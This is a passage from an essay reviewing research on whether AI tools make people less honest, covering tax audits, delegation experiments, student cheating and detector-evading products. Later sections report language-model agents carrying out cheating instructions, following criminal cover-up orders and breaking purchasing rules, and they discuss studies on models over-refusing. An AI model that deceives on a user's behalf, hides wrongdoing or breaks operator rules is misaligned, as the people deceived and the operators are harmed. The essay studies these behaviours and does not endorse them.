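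People who want to evade tax may choose work that pays in cash, so higher evasion among cash workers doesn't show that opportunity causes it. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom the tax authorities chose at random for a thorough audit. Evasion was close to zero for income that third parties reported and substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. The next year, the authorities sent randomly chosen taxpayers a letter threatening an audit. The letters affected how much self-reported income people declared but had no effect on the income that third parties reported. Because the authorities chose the recipients at random, differences in character can't explain the letters' effect.

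In Ecuador, however, a new check mostly shifted misreporting to another line of the tax return. In 2011 and 2012, the tax authority wrote to almost 8,000 firms whose reported revenue was lower than the total their customers, banks and other sources had reported. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) found in *Dodging the Taxman* that only 10–20% of the firms filed a corrected return. When the letter included the authority's revenue figure, 36% of the firms that filed a correction matched it exactly.

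But for every extra dollar of revenue, these firms also reported 96 cents of extra costs, so a firm that admitted to another $100,000 in sales added only about $4,000 to its taxable profit. Firms tended to choose costs that were hard to check, most often "Other Administrative Costs". Some of these costs may have been real, because a firm that hides sales may also hide purchases to look smaller. However, Carrillo and colleagues concluded that the letters had little effect on evasion, because declared profits hardly changed.

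### From stolen motorcycles to fake receipts

The falls in theft and fraud are strong evidence against pure substitution. If everyone who lost an easy method had switched to another, total wrongdoing would have stayed the same. Release explains the results better, because the measures mostly made wrongdoing harder or riskier, and many people then stopped.

Clarke notes the criminologist Richard Wortley's argument that situations can prompt crimes as well as permit them. Some of the original thefts may have been prompted in this way, as when someone who had missed the last bus saw a motorcycle outside a pub. But the helmet law left the motorcycles where they were, so people could still get the idea of stealing one. The law therefore shows what happens when the idea becomes harder to act on, but not what happens when people stop having it.

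The results also don't show that opportunity changes anyone's standards. A man who stole a motorcycle in 1979 and walked home instead in 1986 may have had the same view of theft in both years. The library users who stopped stealing videocassettes may have done so because they thought the cassettes would set off the alarm too, not because they had become more honest.

Applying the theft research to lies requires some care, because a lie needs someone who will believe it rather than an unguarded target. The closest equivalent of a guardian is a person or record that could contradict the lie, such as an employer's report of wages. A restaurant receipt is a weaker guardian because the employee hands it to the accountant herself, and an image generator lets her replace it with her own version. If the card company sent the transaction straight to her employer, the generator would be much less useful.

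Lies may also be easier to displace than thefts. A thief who can't take a motorcycle has to find something else worth stealing, but the Ecuadorian firms only had to change another number on the same form. Similarly, if an employer blocks fake receipts but takes employees' word for their mileage, they could overstate their mileage instead. But the authority had chosen the firms partly for the size of their discrepancies, and an employee who would have faked one receipt for a real lunch is less likely than they were to look for another lie.

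Lies are also harder to count. The owner of a stolen motorcycle usually tells the police, but an accountant who believes a fake receipt has nothing to report. If a company finds fewer fakes this year, its employees may have become more honest or better at forgery. The Danish authorities could measure evasion because they audited people at random. An employer could similarly choose expense claims at random and check each one with the restaurant.

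## How delegating a task to an AI changes honesty

People stopped stealing motorcycles because it had become riskier, probably not because they thought worse of theft. Delegating a task to an AI could affect conscience more directly. Suppose the employee with the lost receipt has an agentic assistant, an AI system that takes actions for its user, such as filing claims. She could tell it to make a fake receipt, or she could tell it to get her lunch reimbursed however it can and not look at what it submits. The accountant may receive a forgery either way, but with the vaguer instruction the employee never asked for one, so her moral discomfort (m in the formula) is probably lower.

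It is also less clear that she has deceived anyone. If she expects a forgery, she is trying to use the assistant to mislead the accountant, but if the possibility never crossed her mind, she is careless at most. A vague instruction lets her avoid asking herself whether she expects a forgery.

### Choosing not to know

Economists call this kind of gap "moral wiggle room", a phrase from a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes the experiment, in which one player, the dictator, chose between two payments. Option A paid the dictator $6 and an anonymous partner $1, while option B paid them $5 each. When dictators could see all the payoffs, 74% gave up a dollar and chose B.

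Other dictators could see only their own payoffs. They knew that option A was equally likely to give their partner $1 or $5, and that option B would give the other amount. They could click a button to find out which, for free, but 44% didn't, and 86% of those took the $6. Among the dictators who clicked and learned that A would leave their partner with $1, only 25% chose it. Before clicking, dictators couldn't know whether A would give their partner $1 or $5, so about the same share probably clicked in each case. If so, the share who chose fairly when A left the partner with $1 fell from 74% to about 48%.

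The extra dollar was worth the same to everyone, so the difference must come from how the choice felt or what people thought they owed. Dana, Weber and Kuang suggested that many people have only an illusory preference for fairness and use ignorance as an excuse. Spiekermann suggests that some people may instead sincerely think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. An employee who thought this way about honesty would feel no guilt about her vague instruction, and she wouldn't be deceiving herself.

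The basic result has held up better than the experiments with moral reminders. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it with a double-blind design. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 56 effects from 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points compared with when people were given the information, a smaller drop than in the original experiment. These studies concern selfishness, though, since a dictator who avoids the information says nothing false to anyone.

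### Hiring someone else to decide

People can also distance themselves from a selfish act by having someone else do it. In three experiments in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), people either decided repeatedly how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

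In apparent contrast, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, found that when people could choose whether to delegate, those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. The people who most wanted to keep the money apparently felt no need for an intermediary. The two results may be compatible, because people who hire repeatedly can drop a generous agent and keep a stingy one. If so, delegation increases selfishness mainly when people can steer the outcome, and AI tools give them many ways to do that.

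### Lying to a machine

People also now make many claims to software that they once made to a clerk. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche tested whether this makes people less honest in *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018). Participants recruited at two universities in Zurich tossed a coin ten times, usually at home, and earned 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for each winning toss they reported. Some reported to an experimenter on a voice call or in a text chat. Others used an online form or an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices.

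| Where participants reported | Wins reported | Implied share of losing tosses reported as wins |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call with a person | 53.8% | 7.6% |
| Text chat with a person | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Automated voice system | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | 61.7% | 23.4% |

Nobody could catch an individual liar in any of the four conditions, and the experimenters promised not to ask follow-up questions. Participants used the same wording in each condition, so the main difference was whether a person heard the report. Reports of eight or more wins were almost three times as common to a machine as to a person, while reports of six or seven were about equally common. This suggests that people avoided claims that would look suspicious to a human listener.

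Cohn's summary for the University of Michigan School of Information gives cheating rates of 9% with a person and 22% with a machine, probably by combining the two human conditions into one figure and the two machine conditions into the other. The paper's rates are the share of losing tosses that participants lied about, not the share of participants who lied. A 9% rate could therefore mean that roughly 9% of participants lied about every losing toss, or that all of them lied occasionally.

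In a second experiment, participants did the coin task once and then chose how to report a second round. About half chose the form. Participants were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose it for each extra win they had claimed in the first round. Some of those who claimed many wins were lucky, so the preference for the form was presumably stronger among those who cheated.

Two earlier studies found no significant difference in honesty between reporting by telephone and by computer. Maréchal and colleagues object that those studies also switched from voice to text when they removed the person. But switching from voice to text made little difference in their own data, so this objection doesn't explain the conflicting results very well. More recent work mostly supports Maréchal and colleagues. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by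 Biener and Waeber in which people were more honest when reporting to a human than to a chatbot.

Protte and Mir Djawadi studied what happens when a machine can catch a lie. Their participants reported a random draw, knowing that a person or a program might check it and impose a penalty. When the checking rules were clear, people cheated by similar amounts whichever was checking. When the rules were vague, they cheated more when the program was checking. Fewer people exaggerated a little, and more were either completely honest or claimed the maximum. An employer who uses software to check receipts might therefore do better to explain how the checks work, unless forgers could use the explanation to pass them.

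In these experiments, people lie to a machine that doesn't help them lie. The results still suggest one reason asking an AI for a fake receipt could be easier than asking a colleague. The colleague would know about the request and might think less of the person who made it.

### Rules, examples and a dial

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, tested delegation to machines directly. In Study 1, which used a version of the die-roll task, 597 Americans earned 1 to 6 cents for each of ten rolls, depending on the number they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, worth 35 cents in total if reported honestly. Reporting ten sixes paid 60 cents, so a participant could gain at most 25 cents by cheating.

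Some participants reported the die rolls themselves. The others instructed a machine to report for them, using one of three interfaces. They could write a rule for each number on the die, such as "if it shows 1, report 6". They could train the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. Or they could set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

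| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| For themselves | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| By writing rules | Every rule was truthful | About 75% |
| By choosing examples | They chose the honest set | About 50% |
| By setting a dial | They set it to "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

In Study 2, a new sample of 801 people could either delegate through the same interfaces or report for themselves. The percentages among those who delegated were almost the same as in Study 1.

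Köbis and colleagues had predicted most of this order. Writing a rule requires a person to spell out the lie, but if she only has to turn a dial towards profit, she can leave the details to the machine and tell herself she never asked for a false report. Of the three methods, the dial is the most like an employee telling her assistant to get her lunch reimbursed however it can.

### How much of the fall is due to AI

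The Max Planck Institute for Human Development warned in its press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, that people request dishonest behaviour from AI systems and that the systems tend to comply. That is accurate, but the first two studies can't support treating the fall in honesty from 95% to 15% as a measure of AI's effect on people.

The experiments used hardly any AI. Participants gave their instructions with a dial, and a short program then changed randomly chosen rolls until the total reached a target. The experiments varied the form of the instruction, but no one used the dial to instruct a human who would fill in the report. A sales manager gives a very similar instruction when she tells her staff to hit the quarterly target and deliberately avoids asking how. To separate the effect of the machine from that of the interface, researchers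 could give every participant the dial and tell half of them that a person will carry out the instruction.

Deniability can't explain the whole drop in honesty. Honesty fell by 20 percentage points when people wrote rules, about a quarter of the total drop, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Someone who writes a rule that turns ones into sixes can't plausibly deny intending to cheat. Perhaps it is easier to write one dishonest rule in advance than to look at a one on the screen and type a six.

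The experiment probably overstated how much the dial reduced honesty, because it counted only one of the seven positions as honest. A person who set the dial at random would have been classed as honest 14% of the time, very close to the figure observed. Most participants probably didn't choose at random, but some may have left the dial near the middle because it seemed a reasonable compromise. Köbis and colleagues got the same main results when they analysed the reported numbers instead of the categories, but a careless setting in the middle would have inflated those numbers too.

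The 95% baseline is also unusually high. In the Zurich experiment, where students rolled the die in private, only about 39% seemed fully honest. In the delegation experiment, the die appeared on a computer screen, so participants could suspect that the researchers knew the true roll. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that this tends to make people more honest. With a private die, more people would probably have cheated on their own, leaving less room for delegation to increase cheating.

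Finally, the interfaces showed people that they could lie. The menu of examples included a set in which every report was a six, and one end of the dial was labeled "maximize profit". People who reported for themselves saw no such suggestion. Some newcomers to the die-roll task don't seem to think of lying, so prompting could explain part of the fall in honesty. A button marked "Write an excuse" could have a similar effect.

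Study 2 is the more relevant of the two for a tool that people are free to ignore. Participants delegated at similar rates whether they had to write rules (53%), could choose examples (51%) or could set the dial (50%). Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate with the dial or the examples, because those offered better cover for cheating. Many people did cheat once they were using these interfaces. If those who kept the task were as honest as the control group, offering the dial lowered honesty from 95% to about 55% across everyone who was offered it.

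### Asking in plain language

People usually instruct AI assistants in ordinary sentences, as they would a colleague, which allows a fair comparison between delegating to an AI and delegating to a person. In Study 3, 390 people reported ten die rolls themselves and also wrote instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot, in random order. They all first watched short videos with examples of honest reporting, partial cheating and full cheating, so everyone had the idea of cheating in mind.

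Writers later said they had intended about 25% of the instructions to ask for some cheating. Independent readers put the figure at 40%, perhaps because writers were reluctant to admit what they had meant. By both measures, people asked for far less cheating than with the dial, and the instructions for the chatbot did not differ significantly from those for the human. But each participant wrote both, and a wish to be consistent might have hidden a small difference.

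Study 4 used a tax task instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then reported their income, knowing that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. This time, people wanted the chatbot to declare less of their income than the human agent, 82.9% versus 85.0% on average. As Köbis and colleagues point out, two percentage points could be a lot of money across a whole tax system. The gap is still tiny compared with the difference between a dial and a rule, and outside readers again couldn't see it in the instructions. The researchers also excluded 257 of the 993 people they recruited for giving instructions that made no sense, often because they had misunderstood the task.

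The clearest sign that people specifically prefer dishonest machines comes from a supplementary experiment in which they chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They favoured dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. They may have felt less guilty about using a dishonest machine, or just trusted it to keep reporting sixes.

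At the end of both Study 3 and Study 4, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. Few people seem to have been eager to cheat by delegating again, at least in these tasks, which took little effort anyway.

### Release, prompting or a lower standard

Of the four cases, most of the effect looks like the borderline kind of release, in which a tool lowers a person's discomfort without changing her standards. The menu and the dial probably added some prompting. This interpretation relies on what people did, because Köbis and colleagues found no clear pattern when they asked about guilt and responsibility after each study.

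There is a little evidence on whether delegating makes people more willing to cheat themselves. Participants in Study 4 reported their own income before, between or after writing the two instructions, in random order. If asking a machine to cheat had lowered their standards, those who did it first should have declared less of their own income. Köbis and colleagues found no effects of order. This is consistent with unchanged standards, but a few minutes isn't long for standards to change.

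Delegating to AI may also change honesty more slowly. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) mathematically models a society in which people choose AI agents to act for them. Nobody's preferences change during an interaction, but the mix of preferences in the population shifts over time. In the model, AI agents that at first increase cooperation can end up reducing the number of people who value it, and so the demand for such agents. No one has shown that this happens to honesty. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists whether delegating to AI makes people more or less honest among the questions that researchers still need to answer. Its co-authors include Iyad Rahwan, a senior author on the *Nature* paper.

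### What the agents did with the instructions

People may get different results when they give the same instructions to humans and to machines. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and gave the same instructions to GPT-4. The human agents could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer of the instructions had wanted. Nearly all agents, human and AI, followed honest instructions. When the instructions called for full cheating, the human agents complied about 40% of the time and language models about 95%.

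The tax task had 145 instructions to declare no income at all, and the agents dealt with them as follows.

| Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Language models | 35% | 4% | 61% |

The models were as likely as people to declare the full amount, but they rarely declared only part of it, whereas human agents often did. Some of those people may have been uneasy about the request. Others may have been obeying it in practice, because the bonus depended on reporting an income in roughly the right range. If the lowest range went above zero, declaring a few cents could earn as much as declaring nothing.

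In both tasks, machines therefore carried out requests for full cheating more than twice as often as people did. How much extra deception this causes depends on what users would have done otherwise. It makes little difference when the user would have lied unaided. But the case of the employee with the lost receipt would be release in the ordinary sense, because she couldn't easily forge one on her own and a colleague with the right skills might well have refused.

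Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse by testing three warnings on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The mildest said that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. A more specific one said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strictest said, "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each warning either in the system prompt, which a company writes and users don't normally see, or at the end of the user's instruction.

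Without a warning, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of requests to cheat fully on the dice task, and the other three models complied with 98%. GPT-4, the oldest model, became mostly honest with any of the warnings. The three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the strict prohibition came at the end of the user's instruction. The strict prohibition in that position was also the most effective warning in the tax task, where the specific warning made no significant difference when placed in the system prompt.

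Users who want to cheat won't add an instruction forbidding it, so designers would have to insert one automatically. They would also need to foresee every kind of lie, from lies about die rolls to lies about restaurant receipts, because the general warning that covers them all was much less reliable.

### Models from 2026

The models in those experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones differ widely in how often they cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports an experiment with seven models in 420 teams of AI agents, where each team included a peer that cheated, acted honestly or stayed silent. With a silent peer, none of the agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated. The cheating rate was between 78% and 83% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Plus, and 100% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

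A model's behavior on one test imperfectly predicts its behavior on the next, as Hartshorne and May found with schoolchildren. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes agents that had a business reason to lie to customers but weren't told to. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rarely lied in most of the areas tested, even though GPT-5.5 is closely related to the model that always cheated in the team experiment. DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on both tests.

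The seriousness of the act matters too. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits in a scenario that involved covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed criminal instructions at least half the time, and seven always did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the four that resisted, although it had complied with nearly every request to cheat on the dice. A model that refuses to hide a violent crime may still help with the small lies that ordinary users are more likely to want.

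In most of these tests, the pressure to cheat came from the situation, not from a user who asked for a lie. That makes them poor substitutes for repeating Study 3 on current models, but more relevant to the employee who asks only for her $48. Whether she gets a forgery may depend largely on which assistant her employer bought. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes company purchasing agents that were supposed to buy from certified suppliers but broke the rule to save money, and openly explained why. A user who reads such an explanation can't claim ignorance afterwards, but she can choose not to read it, as the dictators who didn't click chose not to look.

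Stricter refusals would also have drawbacks. *Blind Refusal* (2026) argues that language models already refuse to help people get around unjust or absurd rules. One of its examples of an unjust rule is an order for a shelter worker to turn away freezing families. An assistant that blocked every false statement would stop the employee's forgery, but it would also refuse to help the shelter worker.

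### What other people accept

If delegating feels better because people expect others to judge a machine's conduct less harshly, they may be mistaken. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, ran two experiments with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. In one, participants rated 11 ways of dividing £10 between two people, from keeping everything to giving it all away. Half read that a person had made the split, and the rest read that the person had handed the decision to a language model. The researchers paid a bonus for matching the most common answer, to encourage participants to report the prevailing norm and not just their own taste.

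Participants rated splits as less appropriate overall when they came from a model, although the most common judgement of each split stayed the same. In the other experiment, participants thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than the same offer from a person. But they considered it just as acceptable for a machine to enforce fairness by rejecting an offer as for a person to do so.

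These ratings concern fairness in dividing money, so applying them to lies takes some guesswork. If people judge honesty the same way, the employee's colleagues won't find a fake receipt more acceptable because her AI assistant made it. But the participants rated the split, not the person who delegated the decision. Her colleagues might blame her less than if she had forged the receipt herself, or they might blame her more for leaving it to a machine without checking what it did.

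## Whether deception rose after AI tools spread

ChatGPT, the first widely used chatbot, came out in November 2022. If it and its successors had made ordinary people much more deceptive, the change should be visible outside the laboratory by now. But many of the available figures count detected deceptions, which can rise even if people deceive no more than before.

If a university confirmed 100 cases of cheating in 2022 and 200 in 2026, cheating may have doubled, but the count could also have risen for other reasons. Staff may have looked harder for it. Students who used to copy from friends, which markers rarely noticed, may have switched to chatbots, which sometimes invent references that a marker can check. Or the university may have banned AI help in the meantime, making something students were already doing an offence.

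Case counts also varied a lot before chatbots existed. *On Perception of Prevalence of Cheating and Usage of Generative AI* (2024) gives the yearly number of cheating investigations at Uppsala University in Sweden from 2004 to 2023. They peaked during the pandemic, presumably because exams had moved online. Researchers could therefore miss an effect of chatbots if they start their comparison at that peak, or mistake the effect of at-home exams for one if they start just before it.

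Counts from AI-detection software are no more reliable. Fortune (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which 43% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 regularly used such software. In a test of 14 detectors, the tools mistook about 20% of AI-written texts for human work, and the worst wrongly flagged half of the human texts. Even a much better tool would flag the work of many honest students. If 1,000 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, a detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 1,250 essays, including 450 written without AI. If the number of AI-written essays then doubled, the number of flags would rise by only 60%.

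Some universities are giving up plagiarism checkers and AI detectors. Times Higher Education's *More universities end Turnitin contracts as concerns mount* (2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have followed Southampton in dropping Turnitin, the best-known plagiarism checker. Chopra's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports that American universities are turning away from AI detectors too. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), which covers the procedures of all 140 British universities, finds that they increasingly rely on declarations, oral examinations and students' own confessions. Universities that depend on confessions will record fewer cases if students learn not to confess.

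### Swapping a friend for a chatbot

Anonymous surveys avoid some of these problems by asking students what they have done. The longest useful series comes from Challenge Success, a nonprofit affiliated with Stanford University, whose co-founder Denise Pope has tracked cheating in American high schools for two decades. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, 60% to 70% of students surveyed in the years before ChatGPT admitted they had cheated in the previous month, and the share was in the same range in 2023.

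In *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), Pope, Victor Lee and colleagues also compared data from three high schools before and after the release of ChatGPT. They found that cheating had stayed fairly stable overall, though some types had changed more than others. Their follow-up, *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026), surveyed 4,354 students at six schools a year and a half after the release and again found no change in the general pattern.

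A monthly total of this kind doesn't show how often each student cheated. A student who copied one worksheet in October 2022 and now has a chatbot do her homework every night counts once in both years. Two-thirds of students were already in the total, so much of any increase in cheating could come from them, and the total would miss it.

Later waves are more informative because they track how often students cheat in each way and include a new question about unauthorised chatbot use. Challenge Success' *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026) compares 13,524 students surveyed in early 2024, 22,460 in the following school year and 6,499 in autumn 2025. Most kinds of cheating hardly changed. Students became less likely to work together when told to work alone, and slightly less likely to copy someone's homework, while their unauthorised use of AI rose slightly.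 This is roughly what we would see if AI were replacing other kinds of cheating, although the mix of schools presumably changed between waves, since their sizes differ so much.

The newest figures come from nearly 30,000 students. *The End of Homework?* (Toppo, 2026) reports that 32.7% had copied homework at least once in the past month and 32.8% had used AI as an unauthorised aid. Pope concludes that students are swapping one shortcut for another. The two percentages can't establish this by themselves because they don't show how many students did both. The share who took at least one of these shortcuts could be anywhere from about a third, if the same students did both, to about two-thirds, if no student did both. The fall in copying across the earlier waves is better evidence for a swap.

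These surveys also provide a rough test of whether students became more willing to deceive. Students report whether they got test questions in advance or gave a false excuse to avoid a test. A chatbot can't supply leaked questions, and few students need one to invent an excuse. If using AI had been lowering their general standards, these older forms of cheating should have risen too, and most of them didn't. This evidence depends on students answering truthfully, and it covers less than two years of the newer question, but it counts against the broadest version of the worry.

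### What students leave out

Students may lie about cheating. If they always concealed the same share of it, their reports would understate the level of cheating but still show the trend correctly. AI could distort the reported trend by adding a kind of cheating that students are less likely to admit or don't recognise as cheating.

Rismanchian and colleagues watched how 70 undergraduates did their coursework, and more than half of those who clearly relied on AI denied it. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports that almost a third of students say they don't use AI in their studies. A sample of 70 is too small to justify doubling every survey figure, but denial on that scale could easily hide a rise in deception of several percentage points.

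Computing students in *When Does It Become Cheating?* (2026) more often chose "Serious Cheating" for help from a classmate or teaching assistant, and "Trivial Cheating" for help from AI. *Psychological Determinants of Academic Integrity in the Use of Generative AI* (Dagtekin and Erkalkan, 2026), a review of 16 texts, describes an Australian survey in which more than a third of students had used a chatbot to help with assessed work, and many of those users didn't think it broke the rules. A student who thinks her teacher would allow it isn't deceiving anyone, so some of what universities call AI cheating isn't deception.

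Researchers can make cheating easier to admit by asking about it indirectly. In one common method, the list experiment, half of the respondents see four harmless statements and the other half see the same four plus "I have used AI to cheat". Everyone reports only how many are true of them. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.1, about 10% of people have cheated with AI, though nobody can tell which ones.

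Igor Chirikov and colleagues used an indirect method in the largest survey of undergraduates' AI use so far, which covered more than 95,000 students at 20 American research universities in spring 2024. Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the University of California, reports that at least 9% of the students who used AI had cheated with it. About two-thirds of students used AI, so at least roughly 6% of all students had cheated with it. Other surveys with similar precautions put the share of college students who cheat with AI at 20% to 34%. Delphino (2025) surveyed a large computing class for *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses*. More than a quarter of respondents admitted to AI plagiarism, but only one student agreed to an interview.

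In Chirikov's survey, 26% of daily AI users had cheated with it, compared with 7% of monthly users. This could mean that habitual use lowers people's standards, or that students inclined to cheat use AI more, and Chirikov says it's impossible to tell which from the data. Daily users also have far more occasions to cheat. If every use carried the same risk of cheating, a student who used AI 30 times as often as a monthly user would have about an 89% chance of cheating at least once. The actual figure of 26% is much lower, so most daily use is presumably honest.

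Students' impressions of each other are even less useful. *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 1,458 teenagers, nearly 60% of whom said that students at their school often cheat with chatbots. A few well-known cheats in a school of 1,000 could lead everyone there to say this. But believing that cheating is common may prompt some students to try it.

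### Time spent on word problems

Records of what students do are harder to distort. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared two types of problem, using 3.2 million attempts made between 2015 and 2025 on ALEKS, a mathematics platform. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. She can't easily do that with a graph problem, because she has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using chatbots, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after November 2022.

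The researchers fitted the following equation to the average logarithm of the time spent on each topic in each quarter.

average log time = topic constant + quarter constant + β × (1 for word problems, 0 for graph problems) × quarters since ChatGPT's release

The topic constant accounts for some topics being harder than others, and the quarter constant accounts for anything that affected both types of problem at once, such as a weaker intake of students. β then measures how fast the time spent on the two types diverged. For high-school students, β was −0.0341. Over 11 quarters, their time on word problems fell to e^(−0.0341 × 11), or 69%, of what it would otherwise have been, a drop of 31%. The drop was 27% for college students and 9% for middle-school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who have less freedom to use chatbots alone.

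The share of problems that students handed over could be smaller or larger than the 31% drop in time, depending on how long pasting takes. If pasting a problem takes a tenth of the time that solving it does, students would have needed to paste only about 16% of them. If it takes half the time, the share rises to 54%.

Much of this was practice, where using a chatbot may break no rule. Using one on the placement tests that ALEKS also runs is closer to deception, because more than 400 American colleges use these tests to decide which mathematics course a new student can take. After ChatGPT's release, response times on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems among students who took the test at home, but didn't fall among those who were supervised. If students had simply become quicker at word problems, times should have fallen in both groups.

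On a small set of randomly assigned questions, students' odds of getting a word problem right rose by 85% at home and fell by 25% under supervision, relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, the share would rise to about 74% at home and fall to about 53% in the test centre. The estimate for supervised students is imprecise, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, though the company doesn't obviously gain from showing that students can get round its product.

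These results are hard to explain only by students switching from copying people to copying AI. Students who copied answers from a friend's screen were already quick before ChatGPT, so changing their source should have made little difference to their times. Much of the fall in times must come from students who used to solve the problems themselves or get slower help. Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI, and some students may have replaced slow help from a person with a chatbot. Still, more students have probably started passing off AI answers as their own than have stopped copying from people.

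The placement test results and the surveys that found no change could both be accurate if the students who already cheated now cheat much more often. The surveys also cover every kind of cheating, while the placement tests cover only one, in a setting where a chatbot is exceptionally useful.

Other outcomes are consistent with this pattern but less directly related to deception. *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes research on more than 26,000 Chinese high-school students. Fewer students than ever are dropping out of university in Australia, and *AI use ‘ignored’ as Australia lauds surging success rates* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that chatbots seem the most likely cause. Students may rely on AI this heavily with or without permission.

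### Misconduct cases and essay mills

Confirmed cases of AI cheating at British universities rose from 1.6 per 1,000 students in 2022–23 to 5.1 in 2023–24, according to figures the Guardian obtained through freedom of information requests and reported in June 2025. Early figures pointed to about 7.5 in 2024–25. Confirmed cases of ordinary plagiarism were on course to fall from 15.2 per 1,000 in 2023–24 to about 8.5 in 2024–25.

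| Confirmed cases per 1,000 students | 2023–24 | 2024–25 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| AI cheating | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| Ordinary plagiarism | 15.2 | 8.5 |
| Both together | 20.3 | 16.0 |

Neither the rise of almost half in the first row nor the fall of a fifth in the last row is a good guide to how much students cheated. Plagiarism software looks for matching text, but chatbots write new sentences, so a student who switches from copying to AI becomes much harder to catch. Many universities also had no separate category for AI misuse in 2023–24, and part of the rise may come from their creating one.

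Contract cheating, in which students buy original essays from essay mills, seems to have been growing before chatbots arrived. *Accused* (2023) cites a review by Newton in which an average of 3.52% of students admitted to it in studies since 1978, compared with 15.7% in studies since 2014. A simple comparison of 2015 with 2025 would therefore attribute to AI some of an increase that was already under way.

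Homework services have lost business to chatbots. Chegg, an American company that sells worked answers and study help, said in May 2023 that ChatGPT was hurting its growth, and its share price fell by almost half in a day. In October 2025 it announced it would cut 45% of its staff, and blamed AI and a loss of visitors from Google. Some of its customers were trying to learn, so the decline doesn't measure cheating, but it suggests that many people who once paid for answers now get them free.

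However, students who used to buy work can account for only part of the AI cheating. Newton's 15.7% is the share of university students who had ever bought work, while 32.8% of the high-school students had used AI without permission in a single month. The groups differ in age and the acts in seriousness, but the buyers still seem too few. Students who used to copy from friends are a much larger source.

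### Products for hiding the evidence

Alongside general assistants, companies now sell products meant for students who want to avoid getting caught. In The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), the journalist Dana Goldstein reports that both large technology companies and small start-ups use social media to promote tools that trick teachers and AI detectors. Humanisers rewrite a chatbot's text so that it reads as if a person wrote it. Autotypers enter the text into a document slowly, with typing errors, so that the document's history looks as if a person typed it. Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, writes that these products now beat the detectors.

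In the earlier formula, a detector raises the expected penalty e and a humaniser lowers it again. If a student would have taken the risk anyway, the humaniser changes only the method, but if the detector had deterred her, it is a case of release. Sales figures would count both kinds of student, along with some honest buyers. A student who writes her own essays, and knows that the worst detectors flag half of human texts, has a reason to run her work through a humaniser before submitting it.

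That excuse doesn't apply to autotypers, which people use to fake a record of work, just as they use image generators to fake a record of a lunch. As with Cluely's slogan, the advertisements are the part of this market most likely to prompt cheating by people who weren't looking for a way to do it.

### Receipts, claims and applications

Outside education, few figures compare the same behaviour before and after AI tools spread, and most come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. AppZen's count of fake receipts, for example, shows how quickly forgers adopted AI, but not whether the total number of fake receipts rose.

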